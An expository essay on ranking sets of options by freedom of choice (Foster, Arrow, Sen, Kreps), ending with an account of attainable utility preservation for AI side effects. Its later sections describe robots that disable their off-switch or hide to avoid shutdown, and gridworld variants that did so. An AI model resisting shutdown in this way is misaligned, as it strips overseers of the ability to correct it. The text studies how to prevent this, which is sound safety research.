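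Foster illustrates the rule with Jill, a graduate who can become a civil engineer. Letting her become a teacher as well increases her effective freedom if at least one of the preference orderings she might turn out to have ranks teaching strictly above engineering. Otherwise it makes no difference. More generally, adding an option to a menu increases her effective freedom when at least one of these orderings ranks it strictly above everything already there.

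The rule can compare menus even when the candidates disagree about every pair of options. Foster imagines Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films, who on some nights wants dancing and no fighting, and on other nights wants fighting and no dancing. There are four films, and her two orderings are exact opposites:

- On a dance night: $w \succ x \succ y \succ z$.
- On a fight night: $z \succ y \succ x \succ w$.

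No film is better than another in both moods. But a cinema showing $w$ and $z$ gives her the best film of the four whichever mood she is in, and one showing $x$ and $y$ never does. So $\{w,z\}$ offers more effective freedom than $\{x,y\}$.

Foster also describes a menu by its *effective opportunity set*, which contains the options on the menu and any others whose addition would make no difference. Formally, a film belongs to this set if, under every candidate, something on the menu is at least as good:

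- For $\{w,z\}$ the set contains all four films, since $w$ is unbeatable on a dance night and $z$ on a fight night.
- For $\{x,y\}$ it contains only $x$ and $y$. Adding $w$ would help on a dance night, and adding $z$ would help on a fight night.
- For $\{w\}$ it contains only $w$, because every other film is better on a fight night.

One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when its effective opportunity set contains the other's. The sets have 4, 2 and 1 members, and Foster suggests using these counts to rank menus that the candidate preferences leave unranked.

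The counts never contradict effective freedom, but they bring back the problem of individuating options. Kamala would be better off with $\{w,y\}$ on a dance night and with $\{y,z\}$ on a fight night, so effective freedom can't rank the two menus. $\{w,y\}$ has the higher count, 3 to 2, because its effective opportunity set also includes $x$. If the world contained two more films that fell between $y$ and $z$ in both orderings, $\{y,z\}$ would have the higher count, 4 to 3, even though neither cinema had changed its programme.

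Adding $y$ to $\{w,z\}$ doesn't increase effective freedom either, because $y$ is never Kamala's favourite. This resembles Klemisch-Ahlert's result about people who may voice only extreme opinions. Here, though, the result depends on what Kamala might want. If she sometimes preferred a balanced film, $y$ would be worth showing.

Effective freedom also avoids Sen's objection to counting. Foster takes three options that every candidate preference ranks as good and three that every one ranks as bad, and lets the preferences differ in all other respects. The three good options offer more freedom than the three bad ones. Adding a bad option to a menu that already has a good one doesn't change its effective freedom, while adding another good option always increases it.

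### Arrow's extension

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a ranking of freedom had to be complete to be of any practical use. In 1995 he proposed giving each candidate a probability and a utility function, and ranking menus by expected indirect utility, the average value of their best option. In Foster's version of the film example, the two moods are equally likely and the utilities are as follows:

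| Menu | Best film on a dance night | Best film on a fight night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{w\}$ | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| $\{y\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{z\}$ | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| $\{w,y\}$ | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| $\{y,z\}$ | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $\{w,z\}$ | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| $\{w,y,z\}$ | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Arrow's ranking agrees with effective freedom wherever effective freedom can rank two menus, provided that every candidate has some chance of being right. It also ranks the pairs that effective freedom cannot. For example, it puts $\{w,y\}$ above $\{y,z\}$.

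That result depends on the extra information. Doubling the utilities for fight nights would raise the average for $\{y,z\}$ to 3 and reverse the ranking, much as rescaling one row did in the factory example. With the original utilities, $\{w,y\}$ is better only if more than three nights in eight are dance nights. But no choice of probabilities or rescaling can put $\{x,y\}$ above $\{w,z\}$.

The averages for single films also don't show how well the films complement each other. All three single-film menus in the table are worth 0, but $w$ and $z$ together are worth 4, while $y$ and $z$ together are worth only 1.5. A designer therefore can't score each option separately and add up the scores, because the value of a menu depends on whether one option is good when the others are bad.

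Foster points out that we can use a range of probabilities when we don't know the exact ones. Someone might know only that Kamala is in the mood for dancing on 40% to 70% of nights. The menu $\{w,y\}$ ranks higher at every probability in that range, so we can rank the two menus without choosing an exact probability. As the range widens, we can rank fewer pairs of menus, and if we allow every probability, only the rankings given by effective freedom remain.

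### When people learn what they want

Both Foster's ranking and Arrow's assume that people get a menu, then find out what they want, and then choose. Suppose Kamala picks a cinema in the morning and a film in the evening, once she knows her mood. If she already knew her mood in the morning, she would have only one preference ordering to consider and could rank each cinema by the film she liked best there.

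Suppose instead that she has to buy a ticket for a particular film in the morning. Having both $w$ and $z$ available no longer guarantees her a good evening, because she has to choose before she knows which one will suit her. For cases like this, Sen proposed a stricter ranking, on which $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ only if one option in $A$ is at least as good as everything in $B$ under every candidate preference.

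Sen's ranking still puts the three good options above the three bad ones, since any good option is better than all the bad ones. But it can't compare $\{w,z\}$ with $\{x,y\}$, because neither $w$ nor $z$ is better on both kinds of night. It can't even establish that the menu of three good options offers at least as much freedom as itself, because the best of the three differs between candidate preferences. When it does apply, it gives stronger information than effective freedom. But Foster finds the case for it somewhat less compelling, because Sen doesn't fully specify how the person chooses from a menu.

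The timing also affects which options are worth keeping. The film $y$ is useless to Kamala if she chooses after learning her mood, but it is the safe choice if she has to choose before, since it gives her 0 on any night, while $w$ could give her −5 and $z$ could give her −3. In an example from Sen, someone who always avoids the worst possible result would pick $y$, and so would prefer $\{w,y,z\}$ to $\{w,z\}$. Sen's uniform ranking leaves those two menus unranked, so we can derive this preference only by specifying how the person chooses under uncertainty.

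So a list of candidate preferences isn't enough. We also have to specify whether people will know which candidate is right when they choose. The same applies to the forest example, because without a survey the government will know no more next year than it does now, and it gains nothing by keeping its options open.

### From one candidate to all of them

How much effective freedom can tell us depends on how many candidates there are. The four films make 15 possible menus and 105 pairs of menus. The table shows how many of those pairs effective freedom can rank, counting ties, and the size of three effective opportunity sets:

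| Candidate orderings | Pairs ranked | Count for $\{w,z\}$ | Count for $\{x,y\}$ | Count for $\{w\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance nights only | 105 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Dance nights and fight nights | 78 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All 24 orderings without ties | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a single candidate preference, effective freedom is indirect utility. Every pair of option sets is comparable, and $\{w\}$ is as good as $\{w,z\}$ because Kamala would never choose $z$.

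At the other extreme, we allow every logically possible ordering. For any film a menu lacks, some candidate ordering ranks that film first. One menu can then be at least as good as another under every candidate ordering only if it contains everything the other does, so effective freedom reduces to set inclusion. The effective opportunity set of each menu is the menu itself, so Foster's count ranks menus by their number of options, which is the ranking Pattanaik and Xu derived from their axioms.

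Four of the 24 orderings are enough to give the same result, if each film is the sole favourite under one of them. Someone who tries to be neutral by including, for every option, a preference that ranks it alone in first place can therefore compare two sets only when one contains the other.

Arrow's method can also lead to counting. Suppose all 24 orderings are equally likely, and give each film a utility from 4 for the favourite down to 1 for the least liked. A menu of one film is then worth 2.5 on average, two films 3.33, three films 3.75 and all four films 4. These averages depend only on the number of films, so the method ranks menus by size. Foster takes this as evidence that counting rests on unrealistic assumptions, because it treats a person as equally likely to prefer a dismal option to a wonderful one as the other way round.

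Under effective freedom, adding a candidate preference ordering can never make two unranked menus comparable, but it can make ranked menus incomparable. The information for comparing menus comes from the orderings we exclude. Foster's good and bad options are easy to compare because he excludes anyone who prefers the bad ones. Allowing every conceivable preference removes this information, though it may seem cautious when we don't know what people want.

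### Choosing the candidates

Using only a person's present preferences avoids having to choose a wider set, but it can miss a loss of freedom because people adapt to what they can get. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) imagines Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools. He then comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, he has lost nothing, since his favourite job is still available, but most political philosophers would say that he is less free than before. Effective freedom can reflect this if whoever chooses the candidate orderings keeps his old one.

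A common proposal is to compare sets of options using the preferences a person could reasonably hold. These might be the preferences the person could have in future, those of their social group, or those that enough people in society share. Costella reports that no definition of this kind has won general agreement.

The philosopher Constanze Binder instead suggests deriving reasonable preferences from the person's own identities or deeper values. The reasonable preferences are all the complete orderings that rank one option at least as high as another whenever all of those identities or values do. Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that outsiders would find it even harder to discover.

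The procedure can also produce too many candidates. If we treat Kamala's two moods as her deeper values, they share no judgements, so every ordering of the four films counts as reasonable. If we used all of those orderings as candidates, one set would offer more effective freedom than another only if it contained every option in the other set and at least one more. $\{w,z\}$ would then no longer rank above $\{x,y\}$, so the two moods alone are more informative than the full set of orderings.

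Costella would rather keep people's actual preferences and use them differently. On this view, options matter partly because people can express what they care about by turning options down. Bob expresses little about his values by choosing to be a farmer if farming was all he could do. Costella argues that a ranking based on this expressive value can reflect Bob's loss without anyone having to decide which preferences are reasonable.

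### Whether possible preferences are the whole story

Arrow held that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". If people knew exactly what they would want, options they were never going to choose would be worth nothing to them. More than a decade later, in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), he still supported this view of freedom as flexibility, though only mildly.

Cote defends the opposing view that freedom also has value of its own. If so, more freedom is always better, other things being equal, even for someone whose future preferences are certain.

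The value of freedom is hard to combine with the value of satisfying preferences in a single ranking. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* reports that a ranking based on both is transitive only if the person's own preferences already include the ranking by freedom. In that case, the paper argues, freedom has instrumental rather than intrinsic value. Without that condition, strict comparisons are still transitive but ties may not be. Someone who values freedom for its own sake could accept this weaker consistency, so the result is a difficulty for their view but does not refute it.

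Cote also suggests that options are valuable because having them can teach people what they want and improve their judgement. Foster's model leaves this out, since Kamala's mood doesn't depend on what the cinema is showing. Fisher and Hanemann similarly assume that what people learn about the forest doesn't depend on whether they develop it. But Jill might need a chance to try teaching before she finds out that she prefers it. If teaching was never open to her, that preference might not appear on anybody's list of candidates, and the list would then show no loss.

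## Whether every ranking of options contains hidden utility functions

Arrow started with candidate utility functions and used them to rank menus. In 1979, the economist David Kreps started instead with a ranking of menus and worked out when someone could reconstruct candidate utility functions from it. Later economists extended the result to nearly every ranking, including some that have nothing to do with what anybody wants.

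### Kreps's theorem

Suppose a diner picks a restaurant now and a dish later. There are finitely many dishes, and the diner has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus. Kreps imposes two axioms on it:

- *Desire for flexibility*: if $A$ contains everything in $B$, then $A \succsim B$.
- *Ordinal submodularity*: if $A \sim A\cup B$, then $A\cup C \sim A\cup B\cup C$ for every menu $C$.

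The first axiom is the set inclusion rule. The second requires that an addition that makes no difference to a menu still makes no difference after the menu grows. If salad adds nothing to a menu with steak, it adds nothing to a menu with steak and fish. This is reasonable for someone whose only uncertainty is about their own tastes. Salad adds nothing to the steak menu when the diner would like steak at least as much as salad in every mood, and adding fish doesn't change that.

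Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when there are a finite set $S$ of "subjective states" and utilities $U(x,s)$ such that the ranking orders menus by

$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{x\in A}U(x,s).$$

Each state stands for a taste the diner might turn out to have. The formula takes the utility of the best dish on the menu for each taste and adds these utilities up. This is the same as Arrow's average, except that each taste's probability is part of its utility.

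*A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) restates the construction behind the theorem. Each menu is assigned a collection containing the dishes already on it and every dish whose addition would make no difference to it. Each collection then defines a taste that gives 0 to every dish inside it and 1 to every dish outside. Foster's effective opportunity sets are collections of the same kind, but Foster derives them from candidate preferences, while Kreps needs only the ranking.

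Suppose the diner ranks {fish} and {steak} equally, ranks {fish, steak} above both, and thinks salad is worse than either and adds nothing to a menu that has one of them. The collections are {salad}, {fish, salad}, {steak, salad} and the full list. The first gives a taste for fish or steak, the second a taste for steak only, and the third a taste for fish only. The full list leaves nothing outside, so it gives no taste. Adding up the three tastes gives 0 for {salad}, 2 for {fish}, 2 for {steak} and 3 for {fish, steak}, which matches the diner's ranking. Other rankings may need different weights on the tastes, but suitable weights always exist.

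We could also represent this diner with two full preference orderings, one with fish first and steak second, and the other with steak first and fish second. So even in this small case, the ranking doesn't determine a single set of tastes.

### Several ways to rewrite counting

Ranking menus by their number of options satisfies both axioms. We already wrote it as a sum with the factory's imaginary customers, who each wanted one product. In Kreps's notation, the sum is

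$$V(A)=\sum_{x\in X}\ \max_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}[a=x]=|A|.$$

Here $X$ is the full list of options, and the single-goal utility $\mathbf{1}[a=x]$ equals 1 if $a$ is $x$ and 0 otherwise. The same rewriting works for relative reachability, a measure from AI research that adds up how easily a robot could still reach each state.

Single-goal utilities are not the only ones that work. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give another set for three options, which here are the three dishes:

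| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Salad | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Any menu with one dish scores 3, any menu with two scores 5, and the full menu scores 6. This gives the same ranking as counting dishes, but the tastes are different, because a diner with a single goal is indifferent between the two dishes they don't want, while no diner in the table is indifferent between any two dishes. Using all six tastes together also gives this ranking, as does Foster's calculation with every ordering equally likely. So if we know only that a person ranks menus by counting dishes, we can't work out which tastes they expect to have, or even how many.

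### Rankings that break Kreps's axioms

Suppose a restaurant critic thinks that a diner has no real choice with fewer than three dishes. If the only dishes are fish, steak and salad, the critic ranks all menus of one or two dishes equally and puts the full menu above them. This breaks Kreps's second axiom, because adding salad improves {fish, steak} but not {fish}. No sum of the kind Kreps used can produce this ranking.

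But another formula can. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, keep only the requirement that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. They show that every utility function representing such a ranking can be written as

$$V(A)=\min_{s\in S}\ \max_{x\in A}U(x,s).$$

They describe this as the reasoning of an extremely pessimistic person, who scores a menu by the taste it satisfies least. The guide's ranking needs only the three single-goal tastes. The full menu scores 1 and every smaller menu scores 0, because a pessimist expects to want whatever is missing. Adding the scores across the three tastes, instead of taking the lowest, ranks menus by how many options they contain.

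This works for any scores $V$ that never fall when a menu grows. For each menu $B$, we define a taste that gives every dish on $B$ the value $V(B)$ and every other dish the highest score of any menu. Under this taste, a menu $A$ gets $V(B)$ if all its dishes are on $B$, and the highest score otherwise. The lowest result over all the tastes is then the lowest score of any menu that contains $A$, which is $V(A)$ because no larger menu scores less than $A$. These tastes are just the menu scores copied into another table, so it's no surprise that we can recover the scores from them.

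Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, returned to sums and relaxed both of Kreps's axioms. As Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique state the general result, every complete and transitive ranking of the menus from a finite list has the form

$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S^+}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s)-\sum_{s\in S^-}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s).$$

The tastes in $S^-$ count against a menu. This makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted by cake and would rather the restaurant didn't serve it, but less sense for the restaurant guide. You can get the guide's ranking by adding the satisfaction of three diners who each want a different dish, then subtracting that of three diners who would each accept anything except a different dish. Menus with one dish score 1 − 2 = −1, menus with two score 2 − 3 = −1, and the full menu scores 3 − 3 = 0. These scores reproduce the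 ranking, but it is hard to believe that they describe why anyone would want three dishes on a menu.

Subtraction also allows rankings that favour having fewer options. If we subtract all the single-goal utilities, the shortest menu ranks first. A robot that tried to destroy as many options as possible would then have "candidate utilities" too, so the existence of such a formula doesn't show whether a rule protects options.

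Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique's general construction uses up to $2(2^n-1)$ tastes for $n$ options, twice the number of non-empty menus. For three dishes, it uses up to 14 tastes to explain a ranking of seven menus. With that many tastes, it is unsurprising that the formula can fit the ranking.

These results don't cover every ranking. None of these formulas can produce a ranking with a cycle, such as Puppe and Xu's ranking of the wrecks, the bicycle and boat, and the working car, because they rank menus by number and a numerical order has no cycles. A single score also can't represent set inclusion, because a score ranks every pair of menus and set inclusion leaves most pairs unranked.

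### What gambles reveal

Dekel and colleagues recovered a unique set of tastes by having people rank menus that include gambles. For example, a menu might offer fish or a coin toss between steak and salad, and the diner would judge whether adding a second coin toss, between fish and steak, makes the menu better.

If the three possible tastes are single goals, the second coin toss adds nothing. Someone who wants only fish takes the fish, someone who wants only salad takes the first coin toss, and someone who wants only steak has a half chance of getting it with or without the second toss. But taste 2 in the table values steak at 2, fish at 1 and salad at 0. Under that taste, the best option on the original menu is worth 1 and the second coin toss is worth 1.5, so adding the toss raises the menu's total over the three tastes from 4.5 to 5. The two sets of tastes disagree about this menu even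 though they agree about every menu of ordinary dishes, so the diner's answer can rule out at least one of them.

More generally, Dekel and colleagues proved that a ranking of menus of gambles determines a unique set of later preferences, as long as each later preference evaluates gambles by expected utility. (If the set is infinite, the uniqueness needs a technical qualification.) Their main condition is that letting a person randomise among the items on a menu doesn't change its value. To express a menu's value as a sum over these later preferences, they also need an independence axiom, which requires that mixing two menus with a third in the same proportions doesn't change their ranking. In *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, Payró (2019) works out the conditions that a finite set of observed choices must meet to fit the theory, so a person's choices can refute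 it.

Gambles also settle whether a taste counts for or against a menu, which ordinary menus may leave open. Dekel and colleagues give a ranking of ordinary menus of three options that has two representations. Both include the same taste, but satisfying it raises a menu's value in one and lowers it in the other. From this ranking alone, we can't tell whether the diner hopes to satisfy that taste or frustrate it.

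But this extra precision comes from extra information about the diner, since someone who counts dishes hasn't said anything about coin tosses. Gorno's result implies that the basic framework for gambles places no additional restriction on how people rank ordinary menus, so any such ranking can be extended to gambles. Counting can be extended in at least two ways, one with single-goal tastes and one with the tastes in the table, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

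Counting every gamble as a separate option won't help. A person can randomise between fish and steak in infinitely many proportions, so allowing this would make the count infinite. Someone who counted this way would violate the main condition of Dekel and colleagues' theorem, so we couldn't use the theorem to infer anything about their tastes.

### Likely tastes and strong tastes

Even gambles don't reveal how likely each taste is. A taste with probability $p$ and utility $U$ contributes $pU$ to the sum, so doubling the utility and halving the probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Here are two descriptions of a diner who wants only fish on some nights and only steak on others:

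| | Chance of a fish night | Value of fish that night | Chance of a steak night | Value of steak that night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fish more often | 3/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Wants fish more strongly | 1/2 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 |

In both cases {fish} is worth 3, {steak} is worth 1, and {fish, steak} is worth 4. The two descriptions also give the same value to every menu of gambles. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, makes the general point that the standard formulas can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. So nobody can use a finished ranking to recover the common scale that the factory's designer had to supply.

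Dekel and colleagues only sketch one remedy, which is to find something whose value doesn't depend on the diner's mood. Money can provide the common scale if it is equally useful on fish nights and steak nights. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, instead look at what people later choose. When both dishes are available, the first row is right if the diner orders fish on three quarters of nights, and the second row is right if the diner orders it on half. Once we know the probabilities, the ranking of menus fixes the relative strength of the tastes.

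Later choices can also test whether the reconstructed tastes are real. If a diner prefers restaurants that serve salad but never orders it, the formula must include a taste for salad that never affects what the diner orders. The diner may predict their own choices badly, but Ahn and Sarver note that this pattern suggests a preference for freedom of choice itself. If the diner instead places no value on salad when picking a restaurant but sometimes orders it, that suggests a taste the diner had overlooked.

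The states can represent information instead of tastes. In *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014) explain rankings of menus by what a person expects to learn about the world before choosing. The government that waited for a survey of the forest's plants wanted flexibility because it expected to learn more, and its preferences could have stayed the same throughout.

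### Whether the utilities were there all along

Some people would conclude from these theorems that anyone who ranks menus has been using candidate utilities all along. The best precedent is Leonard Savage's proof that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) distinguishes two readings of such results. Mentalists think that probabilities and utilities are real features of a person's mind, while behaviourists think that to have them is just to have suitable preferences. On the behaviourist reading, which is common in microeconomics, a diner who ranks menus as Kreps requires has several candidate utilities, whether or not the diner has ever thought about them.

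Rewriting a rule can also reveal a reason to object to it, as Foster's rewriting of the counting rule did. That reason applies no matter how anyone came up with the rule.

On the other side, a printer might rank menus by how many letters they contain, to estimate the ink. Adding a dish always adds letters, so the ranking satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. The letter count is also a sum over imaginary diners who each want one dish and value it by the length of its name. But the printer doesn't care what anyone eats, and has made no assumption about it.

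A behaviourist can reply that the printer isn't choosing where to have dinner, so the ranking of menus by letters isn't the kind of preference the theory is about. That seems right, but then the theorem alone can't show that a ranking contains anyone's utilities. We also need to know that the ranking guides someone's choice of a menu to use later. This matters when a designer or a town council ranks menus for other people. The reconstructed tastes then reflect, at most, what the designer or council expects those people to want, and those expectations may be badly wrong.

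The lack of uniqueness is a bigger problem for the view that the utilities were there all along. Dekel and colleagues observe that part of the appeal of Savage's theorem is that it yields unique probabilities. Counting options is consistent with two sets of tastes that have no member in common, so it's hard to tell which set the person who counts had. The view is much more plausible for someone with well-behaved preferences over menus of gambles, since those preferences determine the set of later preferences. Even then, Dekel and colleagues don't claim to know whether the person foresees those later preferences or only acts as if they did.

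There is also a middle position. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) suggests that people really judge some things more probable than others, and that numerical probabilities only describe those judgements. Similarly, a diner might really prefer the longer menu, while the utilities are just a convenient way to write that preference down.

If "presupposes preferences" means that somebody has to supply facts about what people want, the theorems don't show that counting options presupposes preferences. They start from a finished ranking, and the printer needed to know how to spell, not what people wanted. But the rule still isn't neutral, because a designer can give a trivial option as much weight as a vital one without looking at anyone's preferences.

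The theorems show that every complete and transitive ranking of menus from a finite list contains hidden utility functions, if that means only that some collection of utility functions would produce the same ranking. But when subtraction is allowed, this adds nothing to the fact that the ranking is complete and transitive. Kreps's original version is more informative because it excludes the restaurant guide.

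Neither side can settle whether the options matter only because someone might want them. The woman who objects to a law against leaving her home town is certain that she will never want to leave. Kreps's formula could still represent her ranking of menus by including a state in which she does want to leave, but that state isn't her reason for the ranking. The fact that the formula only redescribes her ranking doesn't show that her freedom has value of its own, either.

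The formula is more useful when someone defends a rule by appealing to what people might want, as Turner and colleagues do in arguing for protecting the factory's machine. A designer who defends counting options this way has to say which possible preferences would justify weighting every option equally, and why anyone should expect the owners to have them.

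## How attainable utility preservation works with random goals

A designer who wants to protect options without knowing which ones the owners will want has to choose some possible goals to protect. Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner and colleagues, generates these goals at random.

### The penalty step by step

The designer supplies a task reward $R$, which may be wrong, and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which the robot measures but doesn't pursue. In the first experiments, each auxiliary function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. One function might assign 0.83 to the state where the robot stands by the door with a crate against the wall, and 0.12 to the same state with the robot one square to the left.

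The robot then learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, its attainable utility under $R_i$ if it starts by taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns this by trial and error. Whenever action $a$ takes it from $s$ to a new state $s'$, it moves its estimate towards

$$R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a'),$$

the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best next action. A single step updates the estimates for every auxiliary function, so thirty functions don't require thirty separate explorations.

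Next, the robot compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the changes:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

It divides this by a scale, usually its total attainable utility after doing nothing, and subtracts the result from the task reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

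The robot then looks for the behaviour that maximises this adjusted reward. The designer sets $\lambda$, and a larger value makes the robot more cautious.

Suppose the factory robot has three random goals and can either drive through the press or go round it:

| Random goal | Attainable after doing nothing | After driving through the press | After going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 9.9 |
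| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 |

Driving through the press changes the three values by 8, 0 and 1, a total of 9. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.45, and multiplying by 0.67, the default $\lambda$ in the first experiments, gives a penalty of 0.30. The penalty for going round is less than 0.01, so the robot will go round unless driving through earns about 0.29 more task reward.

Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't affect the scaled penalty, because it multiplies both the penalty and the scale by ten. But doubling the rewards for goal 1 alone raises the scaled penalty from 0.45 to 0.57. Adding a constant to every reward also changes it. At a discount of 0.996, an extra 0.1 per step adds 25 to each attainable utility in a task that never ends. The changes still total 9, but the scale is now 95, so 0.45 drops to 0.09. Dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action,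 an alternative Turner and colleagues mention, avoids this second problem. Neither scale determines how much one goal should count against another. Drawing every reward from the same interval sets those weights by convention, much as the factory's designer had to set them by hand.

A designer can start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the robot does something useful. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner worried that if competing firms could all make this adjustment, each would be under pressure to allow a little more impact than the last. Turner expected some to go too far.

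### Why increases count too

It seems odd to penalise a robot for becoming better at something. If goal 3 turns out to be the correct goal, driving through the press has helped.

Turner and colleagues penalize increases in attainable utility as well as decreases because the designers need to be able to switch the robot off and correct it. Suppose the robot predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown. It can achieve nothing under any of its auxiliary functions once it is off, so hiding would raise its attainable utility under nearly all of them. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding. When increases are penalized too, hiding becomes one of the robot's most heavily penalized actions, while accepting shutdown incurs no penalty because it would have happened anyway.

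This works only if the robot looks far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an example with a single auxiliary function, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on. The robot will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. At a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But if the robot disables the switch on the first step, the formula above gives a penalty of only 1, because the robot could have waited one step and still disabled the switch on the second.

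Their remedy is to simulate further ahead. The robot simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares its attainable utilities at the end of each simulation. By then the robot is on in one simulation and off in the other, so the penalty is large. The robot needs a model of its world to do this.

### Choosing a baseline

The robot compares the results of its action with a baseline, which is what would happen if it did nothing from now on. Turner and colleagues call this the stepwise inaction baseline, and they chose it after rejecting two alternatives.

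One baseline was the starting state. A robot that compares everything with that state will incur a penalty for changes it didn't cause, such as the hands of a clock moving, and may try to stop them.

The penalty can also be measured against the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. Suppose a robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. Without the robot, the vase would break, so the robot keeps incurring a penalty as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

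The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The clock moves whether or not the robot acts, so the robot has no reason to stop it. And once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to undo its own work.

But sometimes a robot should undo what it has done. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Turner an example from a paper by Krakovna and colleagues. A robot opens the front door on its way to the shops, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing. Closing the door therefore changes what the robot can achieve, so the robot incurs a penalty for closing it. Simulating further ahead makes the problem worse. The robot then incurs a penalty for opening the door, because the simulation assumes it will leave the door open, and another for closing it.

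Turner and Filan discussed two ways to distinguish the vase on the belt from the vase in the draught. The robot could treat people's responses to its actions differently from the effects of the wind, or offset the effects of its means but not of its ends. Turner expected both approaches to become messy and exploitable in edge cases, and had no clean solution.

A more basic problem is that some situations have no harmless way to do nothing. Letting go of the wheel while driving on a motorway, for example, is dangerous. Turner suggested that a good default keeps the robot able to pursue whatever goal its designers might later give it, but thought this account was incomplete. If that is roughly right, whoever picks the default has already judged which options are important before drawing any random goals.

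### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in 2019 in five gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which the robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. The task usually paid 1 for reaching a goal square, and each world contained one possible side effect:

- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner, from which the robot can never retrieve it.
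- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- *Correction*: disabling the off-switch.
- *Offset*: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The robots got no information about which effects were bad. The experimenters recorded a hidden score, which was the reward the robot had earned, with 2 subtracted if it caused the side effect.

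By default, the robot had 30 auxiliary functions, a $\lambda$ of 0.67 and a discount of 0.996. It explored for 6,000 episodes, moving at random in the first 4,000. The experimenters averaged the hidden score over 50 trials, drawing new auxiliary functions for each.

They then changed one design choice at a time. "Model-free" in the table means a robot that learned from experience and used the one-step comparison in the formula. The other versions of attainable utility preservation planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, using auxiliary values that the model-free robot had learned. "Standard" is a robot with no penalty, and a tick means the best available outcome:

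| | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model-free | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Decreases only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Standard | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The failures match the reasons for the design. The model-free robot disabled its off-switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1, because the one-step comparison hardly penalised disabling it. The robot that counted only decreases disabled the switch because staying on didn't decrease anything. The starting-state baseline made the robot block the pallet, and the never-acted baseline made it put the vase back.

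Correction is an unusual test because the robot couldn't reach its goal without disabling the off switch. A tick there means the robot let itself be shut down with the task unfinished.

A $\lambda$ above 1 also keeps the robot from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can't collect reward under any auxiliary function. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. This is 0.33 when $\lambda$ is 0.67, but negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

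The table doesn't show that random goals measure options better than other methods do. Relative reachability, which measures access to states, failed two of the five tests, but it also used the never-acted baseline and counted only decreases. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their baseline and their way of counting changes, and they attribute the better results to those two choices. It is more surprising that random goals worked at all, and that five goals were enough in these experiments.

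### Why so few random goals were enough

Turner and colleagues' explanation is that attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport, or to most other places, as quickly. Without this correlation, they argue, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before finding one that happened to penalise the side effect.

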